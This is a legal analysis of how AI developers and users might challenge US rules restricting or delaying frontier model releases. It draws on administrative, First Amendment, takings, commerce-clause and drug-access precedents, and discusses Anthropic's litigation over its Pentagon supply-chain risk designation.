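A reasonable value for *s*, the chance that a court finds that the rule restricts speech, is 0.7. For Statute A, suppose a court that finds this has a 75% chance of treating the rule as content-neutral, and that the rule survives 85% of the time if treated as content-neutral and 30% of the time if treated as content-based. Then *u*, the chance that the rule survives such a finding, is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.71, and the statute's overall chance of surviving is about 80%. For Statute B, *u* is perhaps 0.15, which gives an overall chance of about 40%.

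Raising *s* to 0.9 lowers the figure only to about 74% for Statute A, but to about 24% for Statute B. Whether a model is speech therefore matters much more to a government that wants broad discretion than to one willing to accept deadlines and fixed tests.

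## Whether a developer could defeat a release rule on other grounds

A developer that loses a free speech challenge can still argue that officials lacked the power to make a release rule, applied it unfairly, acted to punish the company, or took its trade secrets. If a state made the rule, the developer can also argue that it conflicts with federal law or burdens interstate commerce. No court has ruled on any of these arguments in a case about releasing an AI model, but good precedents support several of them.

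### Whether existing law gives officials the power

A president cannot require approval for a product without legal authority. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Existing statutes offer weak support for a general release licence. Export law covers foreign access, so it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from serving American citizens. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President give defence orders priority and collect information about industry, and the Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to demand reports on large training runs. The act also lets the President allocate materials and services, but it allows control of general distribution in the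 civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence. Using the act to keep a model from everyone would be a stretch.

Since Loper Bright overruled Chevron (1984), an agency can no longer expect a judge to accept such a stretch of a statute just because the text is unclear. Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term or set a standard, and a judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

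A release rule could also fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to stop the EPA from using a rarely invoked provision to move electricity generation away from coal.

Learning Resources v. Trump, decided on 20 February 2026, concerned tariffs that President Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency, and the government argued that this included taxing imports. The Court disagreed, 6–3. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) stresses that the six justices in the majority split over the major questions doctrine. King, Farah and Clark's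 *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (2026) reports that only three of them relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected the argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). That would help a developer, since officials would almost certainly defend a release rule on security grounds. But a developer may not need the doctrine, because no existing federal statute mentions approval of AI models before release. The government lost the tariff case even though tariffs are a familiar way to regulate imports.

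A new statute would remove most of this objection. Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, and it only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is easy to meet. In National Broadcasting Co. v. United States (1943), the Court accepted a law that told officials to license radio stations in the public interest. So the vague Statute B, which would probably fail on free speech grounds, might survive this objection.

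Courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's use of private assessors too. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help calculate telephone charges because the FCC kept the final decision, as the commerce secretary would under the bill.

### Notice, reasons and delay

Even officials with clear authority may have to tell a company what the problem is before they act. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon close to airspace that the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated due process by not giving Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before Ralls lost its property. The court could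 hear this constitutional claim even though the statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision itself.

Although export law is exempt from the APA, Anthropic could have made a similar argument against the June export letter, because it was already selling Fable 5 and the letter gave no details of the danger. A developer waiting for its first approval has a weaker case, because due process protects only an interest that the law already recognises. The developer would have such an interest if a statute required approval of every model that passed a fixed test. Ralls gives a company access only to unclassified evidence, so if the benchmark were secret, the developer might learn little more than that its model had failed.

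Where the APA applies, a developer can also challenge the agency's reasoning. An agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Suppose an agency refuses Heron because the model broke into a simulated network, without considering that the public version has a filter against such attacks. A judge would probably send that decision back to the agency. If the agency had tested the filter and found it too weak, the developer would be disputing a technical judgement, and judges rarely overturn those.

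A developer would find it harder to challenge an agency's delay than a poorly explained decision. Under Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take, so a developer in a voluntary review cannot force the agency to act. If the law does require a decision, judges apply the factors from Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC (1984), mainly whether Congress set a deadline, whether the delay threatens people's health or only their finances, and what other work the agency would have to postpone.

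AbSolutions v. Kennedy, filed in November 2026 against the health secretary, is a pending suit over a stalled medical device review. Unlike the June order on AI, device law sets deadlines for most applications. Even a successful suit can be slow. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit found that the State Department had taken far too long over an Iranian opposition group's request to be removed from the list of terrorist organisations, but gave the department four more months to decide.

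### Anthropic's suits over its supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best evidence of how judges treat an AI developer that accuses the government of punishing it. The department had used Claude since 2024, including, from March 2025, a version built for national security work. Anthropic's terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

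On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations followed under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

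Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the first designation and the public orders in federal court in San Francisco. The second statute sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

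The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what a company must prove to show retaliation. The company must have engaged in protected speech, the government's response must be severe enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and the speech must have been a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

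Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the four-page memorandum behind the designation cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one in the department had called the two usage limits a security risk in the two years they had been in place. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, a senior official wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

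The judge, citing Ralls, also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. The government had warned in the memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped defending its claim. A short hearing would have exposed the mistake. Officials could make the same kind of error if they restrict a model because they misunderstood a test.

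In April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the second designation during an active military conflict. It weighed the security interest against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

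The two courts applied different laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while section 4713 also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority read "manipulate" to include openly limiting what a product does, whatever the reason. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading fits the rest of the provision better, since the other words mostly describe hostile acts.

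The courts also differed over the facts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic can only supply a new model, which the department tests before use. The majority also considered the lack of a prior hearing harmless, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning would greatly weaken Ralls, since officials can nearly always claim that they would have made the same decision after a hearing.

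Both cases may continue. Axios expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's August ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government had already appealed her March order, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

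A developer that criticised a release rule and then failed a review would usually have much less evidence of retaliation than Anthropic did. If Heron had really failed its test, the agency could show that it would have refused any developer with the same result. Winning would not guarantee release, because a court that threw out a vindictive refusal would normally let the agency review the model again. Judge Lin similarly left the department free to choose another supplier.

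### When a request to delay becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company to delay a model, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech. The Rhode Island commission in Bantam Books had no power to ban a book, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers later visited distributors to ask how the distributors had responded.

NRA v. Vullo (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association alleged that after a school shooting she offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, but this immunity would not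 prevent a court from ordering officials to stop such conduct.

Lower courts commonly consider four factors, and the justices found them useful in Vullo. Applied to a request to delay Heron, they might look like this:

| Factor | Probably persuasion | Probably coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials ask for two more weeks and explain why | Officials demand an answer within the hour |
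| Power over the company | The request comes from CAISI, which cannot block a release | It comes from the office that issues export controls |
| How the company understood it | It negotiates, as it has before | It cancels the launch at once and records its fear of punishment |
| Mention of consequences | None | Officials mention its federal contracts |

The June request to OpenAI falls between the columns, because the government had just restricted a competitor's models but no known document contains a threat to OpenAI. The Anthropic rulings make a vague request more worrying for a developer that also sells to the Pentagon, because the developer now knows what officials can do to its other business.

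This argument also depends on a court accepting that releasing a model is speech. Otherwise, the developer would have to argue that officials used threats to impose a rule they had no authority to make.

### Trade secrets handed to reviewers

A reviewer may need a model's weights, training methods and unpublished test results, which would be very valuable to competitors. The leading case on such material is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them.

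Whether the government had to pay Monsanto depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified in advance how the agency would use and disclose data, so a company that still submitted it had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell. An AI release law could therefore probably require developers to share secrets with reviewers if it stated the terms clearly beforehand.

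A developer would reply that selling an ordinary product is not a favour from the government. The Supreme Court took that view of selling raisins in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), and distinguished Monsanto because the pesticides in that case were dangerous. The government would have to persuade a judge that a frontier model is closer to a pesticide than to an ordinary product, which should be fairly easy with evidence that the model has serious hacking ability.

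Even a good property claim would rarely stop a review, because the usual remedy is compensation afterwards. It would also be hard to value secrets that only a few government testers had seen. A statute that limits who may copy the weights protects the developer better. The general federal law against officials disclosing trade secrets also helps, though it can't undo a leak.

### State rules and federal attempts to override them

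California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 rely on disclosure, so a developer that complies can generally release its model when it chooses. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and, by the time it releases a new model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

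The Trump administration wants national rules to replace such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a developer would need a federal statute, or a regulation that Congress authorised, that overrides the state law or conflicts with it. The voluntary federal review does not override or conflict with California's law, since a company can take part in the review and also publish the reports California requires.

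The developer could also argue that a state is regulating the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden their trade excessively. In National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), farmers challenged a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, when nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

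That ruling makes SB 53 hard to attack on this ground, because the law treats developers from every state alike, and several of the largest are based in California. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's local benefits against its burden on trade, so a stricter law would leave a developer more room to challenge it. A ban on publishing a model's weights would be a better target than a ban on hosting the model. If a state banned Heron as a hosted service, the developer could try to block users there and serve everyone else. If the state banned publication of Heron's weights, the developer could not keep the files out of that state and might have to withhold them everywhere.

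### National security and the reluctance to sue

Judges defer most to officials' predictions of danger and much less to their readings of a statute. In the tariff case, the President's claim of an emergency did not change the meaning of "regulate". In Anthropic's Washington case, by contrast, two judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth about a security risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin accepted that Hegseth deserved deference but examined whether his own officials had behaved as if the danger were real. A developer should therefore argue first, if it can, that the rule exceeds the statute, and challenge the security judgement mainly where the government's conduct contradicts it.

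Developers have good reasons not to sue. The agency that reviewed one model will probably review the next, and a lawsuit could force the company to disclose embarrassing safety failures. A court ruling can also take longer than a negotiation. Even Anthropic's March injunction, which came very fast, took 17 days, and the June export controls lasted only 18 days.

Anthropic sued in March because the measures threatened billions of dollars in revenue that year, and because the government had presented them as permanent. The company still had relations with the government after suing, and within weeks of the first ruling it was discussing Mythos with White House officials. But when officials restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a customer brought the lawsuit.

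## Whether users could win earlier access in court

Users who want early access to a frontier model have less bargaining power than its developer, so they may be more tempted to sue. No US court has decided whether a user has a right to a model before officials allow its release. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, dropped its case before a judge ruled. In the closest decided cases, patients sought access to unapproved drugs and lost, although their reasons for wanting early access were about as strong as any AI user's could be.

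### Cancer patients and laetrile

In the 1970s, many cancer patients wanted laetrile, a name for several compounds related to a substance in fruit seeds, which the FDA had not approved. Juanita Stowe, a patient, and her husband sued in 1975 to stop the government from blocking interstate shipments. After she died, Glen Rutherford and another patient continued the suit on behalf of all terminally ill cancer patients. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and nearby states, ruled for them in 1978. It reasoned that "safe" and "effective" have no meaning for people who will die of cancer regardless of treatment.

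The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Drug law has no exception for dying patients, and the justices refused to add one. They held that a drug is unsafe even for a dying patient if the possible benefit does not offset the possible harm. Doctors often cannot tell who is terminally ill until the patient has died, so a patient wrongly thought to be dying might abandon a treatment that would have worked. An exception would also have covered every drug, and the justices cited earlier cancer "cures" made from turpentine or Limburger cheese. In a trial of 178 patients, published in 1982, laetrile had no substantive benefit, and some patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning.

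In *Rutherford*, the Supreme Court interpreted only the statute and sent the constitutional question back to the Tenth Circuit. That court rejected the patients' claim in a few sentences in *Rutherford v. United States* (1980). It held that the Constitution protects a patient's decision whether to have treatment, but that the government may limit the choice of medication.

If Congress passes an AI release law without an exception for urgent need, then under the Supreme Court's decision a user could not expect a judge to add one.

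### The Abigail Alliance

Frank Burroughs founded the Abigail Alliance after his 21-year-old daughter, Abigail, died of cancer in 2001 without getting the experimental drugs she had sought. In 2003, the group asked the FDA to let companies sell terminally ill patients drugs that had passed phase 1. The FDA refused, noting that most experimental cancer drugs can be lethally toxic, and the group then sued.

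It relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read this as protecting some rights that the Constitution does not list, such as the right to marry. Under Washington v. Glucksberg (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on assisted suicide, a plaintiff must describe the claimed right carefully and show that it is both deeply rooted in American history and tradition and essential to liberty. If the right meets this test, the government must satisfy strict scrutiny. Otherwise it needs only a rational basis.

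In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the patients. Judge Judith Rogers found that for most of American history, the government had not blocked access to new drugs. She also relied on *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), in which the Supreme Court assumed that a competent person may refuse life-sustaining treatment. She reasoned that if patients may refuse treatment and die, they may also take a risk to live. The ruling sent the case back so that the FDA could try to justify its policy under strict scrutiny, but did not itself give patients access to any drug.

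The full D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside and decided against the patients, 8–2, in its second *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* decision (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented from the panel's ruling, wrote for the majority. He pointed out that American governments had restricted dangerous drugs since a Virginia act of 1736, and that passing phase 1 does not show that a drug is safe for general use. Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, but reliable clinical trials were themselves fairly new. He also argued that a lack of earlier regulation does not create a right, just as nobody has a constitutional right to drive as fast as they like because speed limits are recent.

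Griffith also doubted that a constitutional right could depend on whether a drug had passed phase 1, since the FDA can change what it requires at that stage. A claimed right to use an AI model once it has passed its first gate would have the same weakness.

The patients also cited three old legal doctrines that protect people trying to save a life. Rogers, now in dissent, accepted all three as evidence of a tradition.

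| Doctrine | Rogers's argument | The majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: breaking a rule to avoid a greater evil | The law has long let people sacrifice another's property to save a life | Congress already weighed the competing values when it wrote drug law |
| Interference with rescue: preventing someone from giving necessary aid | The FDA stands between the patient and the only remaining help | Nobody knows yet whether an unproven drug is necessary aid |
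| Self-defence: using reasonable force against an attacker | A diseased cell can threaten a life as an attacker does | Taking a drug with no proven benefit is not reasonable force |

Rogers replied that the majority had confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake, even if nobody knows whether the car will stop in time. She is right about the logic. But the majority also cited evidence that only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval, so most patients who took such a drug would have accepted its risks for nothing. Rogers would have recognised the right first, then had the trial court consider such evidence when deciding whether the FDA could justify its policy.

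The Supreme Court declined to hear *Abigail Alliance* in January 2008, according to CertPool's docket. The lower court's decision still has influence, and the Sixth Circuit cited it in 2023 when rejecting parents' claims against Tennessee's ban on certain medical treatments for minors.

The best-known scholarly case for the patients, Volokh's *Medical Self-Defense, Prohibited Experimental Therapies, and Payment for Organs* (2006), came before the full court ruled. Volokh argued that the government may restrict people's efforts to save their own lives only when a very important interest requires it, and that no such interest justifies a total ban on experimental drugs. In one example, Alice is seven months pregnant and her pregnancy threatens her life. When Volokh wrote, she would have had a constitutional right to an abortion even though the fetus could survive outside the womb. Volokh thought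 a patient with a fatal disease should have a similar right to defend herself.

Snead (2007), in *Unenumerated Rights and the Limits of Analogy*, replied to Volokh that a right to medical self-help has no roots in the nation's history and tradition. Volokh explains well why survival deserves special weight, but under *Glucksberg* a judge also needs evidence that American law has treated this kind of access as a right, and Snead has the stronger argument on that point.

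In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of the legal support for the abortion comparison by overruling *Roe v. Wade* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, on which both Rogers and Volokh had relied. The Court also confirmed the historical test for unlisted rights and gave laws that do not affect such rights "a strong presumption of validity". The Mississippi law at issue had an exception for medical emergencies, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state may ban an abortion that would save the woman's life. A small part of the self-defence argument may therefore survive, but a new plaintiff would have much less to cite than the Abigail Alliance did.

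### A patient, a hospital and a business

Suppose a federal law keeps the fictional model Heron from general release because it failed a safety test, and three users sue.

The first is a cancer patient whose doctors want Heron to search the research literature and her genetic data for a treatment. The problem is realistic, since Fable 5 passed most biology questions to an older model when it launched. Her constitutional claim is the strongest of the three because her life is at stake. She can also make an argument that the Abigail Alliance could not. Drug law protects patients from the drugs they take, whereas this law protects strangers from misuse of Heron, and a supervised cancer clinic is unlikely to misuse it.

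She would probably still lose. There is no history of a right to use an unreleased AI model. She could instead claim a right to seek medical knowledge, which has plenty of history, but Griffith rejected a similarly broad description of the patients' claim. Heron is also less likely to save her than a drug would be, because it might find nothing, and a drug that it did find might need the FDA's permission too. Under rational basis review, the government would only have to suggest a plausible reason for refusing exceptions, such as the risk that someone would steal a clinic's login.

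The second user is a hospital that wants Heron to find flaws in its network before criminals do. Self-defence fits this case better than it fits a disease, because the attacker is human. There is also better evidence that such models work than there is for most phase 1 drugs, given the thousands of flaws that Glasswing partners found. But a hospital has no life of its own to defend. A judge might let it rely on its patients' rights, but then Abigail Alliance would again be the main obstacle. The tradition is also weak, since US law generally forbids victims of cyberattacks to break into the attacker's computers. The hospital's need is probably the most urgent and the easiest to prove, so it would do better under a statutory exception than in a constitutional case.

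The third user, a software company losing customers to competitors with early access, has almost no chance on this ground. In Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices thought the law might be wasteful, but they required only that legislators could have had a reason for it.

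### The right to receive information

The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Post Office held foreign mail that it considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement because people might be afraid to ask. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Court held that Georgia could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his home, partly because the Constitution protects the right to receive information and ideas.

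Lamont is particularly useful to AI users because the Court relied on the addressee's rights. It didn't matter whether a foreign government had any right to send the magazines. A user could similarly argue that a model's answers deserve protection because a person wants to read them, even if no person wrote them.

United States v. Reidel (1971) limits how much Stanley helps users. The Court held that a right to possess obscene material at home does not give anyone a right to sell it. On that reasoning, a user might have a good defence against punishment for running a model at home but still have no right to make the government let a company supply it.

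Murthy v. Missouri (2024) sets the main limit on these claims. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They argued in part that they had a right to hear the people whose posts were removed. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that they lacked standing to seek a preliminary injunction. It said a listener needs a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker", because otherwise any user of a platform could sue over the removal of anyone's posts.

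A member of the public who wants to try Heron has no such connection. A company that already pays the developer for access has a better argument, and a laboratory that lost its place in a preview after officials objected has a better one still. Any of them would also have to show that the government caused the exclusion. That was difficult in Murthy because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and a developer may also have its own reasons for limiting a preview.

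A user who established standing would mostly repeat the developer's free-speech arguments. The user would probably lose against a release law with fixed tests and deadlines, but would have a fair chance against one that let officials refuse a model for any reason. Such a suit is most useful when the developer wants to release the model but is afraid to sue. If the developer doesn't want to release it, the user has no willing speaker to hear.

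### Choosing the early users

Under the June order, the developer and the government select early users together. The Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to treat people equally, so a rejected company could complain that officials treated it worse than a similar company.

Courts would usually uphold selection for security reasons against this claim. Officials again need only a rational basis, unless they discriminate on a ground such as race or religion. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a single homeowner whose village had demanded a strip of land more than twice as wide as usual before it would connect her to the water supply. But in Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), the Court warned that such claims fit poorly where officials must make many individual judgements. Choosing 60 trustworthy companies from thousands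 of applicants is much more like the situation in Engquist.

A company would have a stronger case if it had evidence that officials excluded it for criticising the administration, as Anthropic's success in San Francisco shows. Even if it won, it might not be chosen in a fair selection. The government could also end early access for everyone, which would remove the inequality without helping the company.

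Foreign users abroad have even fewer legal grounds, because the Supreme Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020) that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreign citizens inside the country have constitutional rights, so Anthropic's foreign employees in California could have raised claims against the June export letter that its customers in Paris could not.

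A foreign company may still have a claim under a statute. In 2021, a judge in Washington used the Administrative Procedure Act to block a Defense Department designation that would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. Export decisions are largely exempt from that act, so it would have helped little against the June controls. An American working with the foreign user might also sue to protect their own right to receive information.

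### When the developer is the one refusing

None of these constitutional claims works against a company that withholds a model by its own choice. In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private nonprofit that ran public-access television channels, even though New York City had chosen it to run them. Griffith asked in passing whether the Abigail Alliance's theory would let patients force drug companies to supply them. The Alliance had offered no details and had sued only officials.

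Patients who did sue manufacturers had to rely mainly on promises, and the results depended on how definite the promise was:

- In Dahl v. HEM Pharmaceuticals (1993), patients had joined a trial of a drug for chronic fatigue syndrome after the company promised them a year's free supply afterwards. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that made the company keep its promise.
- In Abney v. Amgen (2006), the company stopped a trial of a drug for Parkinson's disease, and a group of participants who believed that it was helping them sued to keep getting it. They lost in the Sixth Circuit because their agreement was with the researchers, and Amgen itself had promised them nothing.
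- In Gunvalson v. PTC Therapeutics (2008), the mother of a teenager with muscular dystrophy said that the company had assured her he would get its experimental drug. A trial judge ordered the company to supply it, but the Third Circuit reversed the order because she could not show a clear promise.

An AI customer with a signed contract for early access to a named model would be in roughly the same position as the patients in Dahl. Most customers have only general terms of service, which let the developer decide what to offer. Even a clear contract would not help while a law forbids the release, because a court will not order a company to break the law.

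Competition law offers a little more to the software company. A single developer may normally choose its customers. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court declined to use antitrust law to make a dominant telephone company give rivals better access to its network. But companies that agree to shut out a competitor can be sued. In Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores (1959), a small appliance shop alleged that a larger store next door had persuaded manufacturers not to supply it, and the Court allowed the suit to proceed. A security company would have a similar claim if competitors who already had Heron had arranged with its developer to keep it out. It would need evidence of that agreement, since the developer could well have rejected the company for security reasons.

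Some statutes also limit whom a company may refuse. For instance, federal law bars racial discrimination in making contracts. But no general federal law requires a developer to supply a model because someone needs it.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, resembles the statutory right that users lack, but it applies when the government restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources privately for lawful purposes. Such a restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include software and machine learning. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar measures.

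If Montana itself passed a rule against running certain models, a resident with a copy of a model's published weights would have a strong argument under the act. The state could reply that preventing serious cyberattacks is a compelling interest, but it would have to show that a narrower rule would not work. The legislature could also repeal or amend the act, which is an ordinary statute. There is no known published ruling on the act.

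The act would do little for the three users who want Heron. It limits state and local government, so it doesn't oblige a developer to supply anything. A state law also can't override a federal one, so a federal order restricting Heron would still apply in Montana. Laetrile is a close precedent, since 17 states had legalised it by 1979 but the federal ban on shipping it between states remained in force.

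### How patients got earlier access

Patients who wanted unapproved drugs won far more from regulators and legislators than from judges. In 1987, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA made it easier to treat seriously ill patients with drugs still in trials. Congress wrote expanded access into the statute in 1997. While the Abigail Alliance's case was before the courts, the FDA proposed clearer rules for individual patients and groups, and adopted them in 2009. Congress passed the Right to Try Act in 2018. Satel's *Right to try, right to buy, right to test* connects the Right to Try movement to the principle behind Volokh's essay, so an argument that failed in court may still have helped persuade legislators.

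Griffith encouraged the Alliance to take its case to Congress and the FDA, and AI users should probably do the same. A hospital that wants emergency access to Heron has a better chance of getting it written into a release law than of persuading a judge that the Constitution requires it. How much a court could then help the hospital would depend heavily on the law's wording. If the law lets an agency grant exceptions at its discretion, a rejected hospital can argue little more than that the decision was unreasonable. If the law requires the agency to approve any hospital that meets set conditions, and to answer within 48 hours, the hospital has a right that a court can enforce.

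Even that right would leave the developer free to refuse, unless Congress also required it to supply the model. Drug law has never required manufacturers to supply unapproved drugs, even to dying patients.
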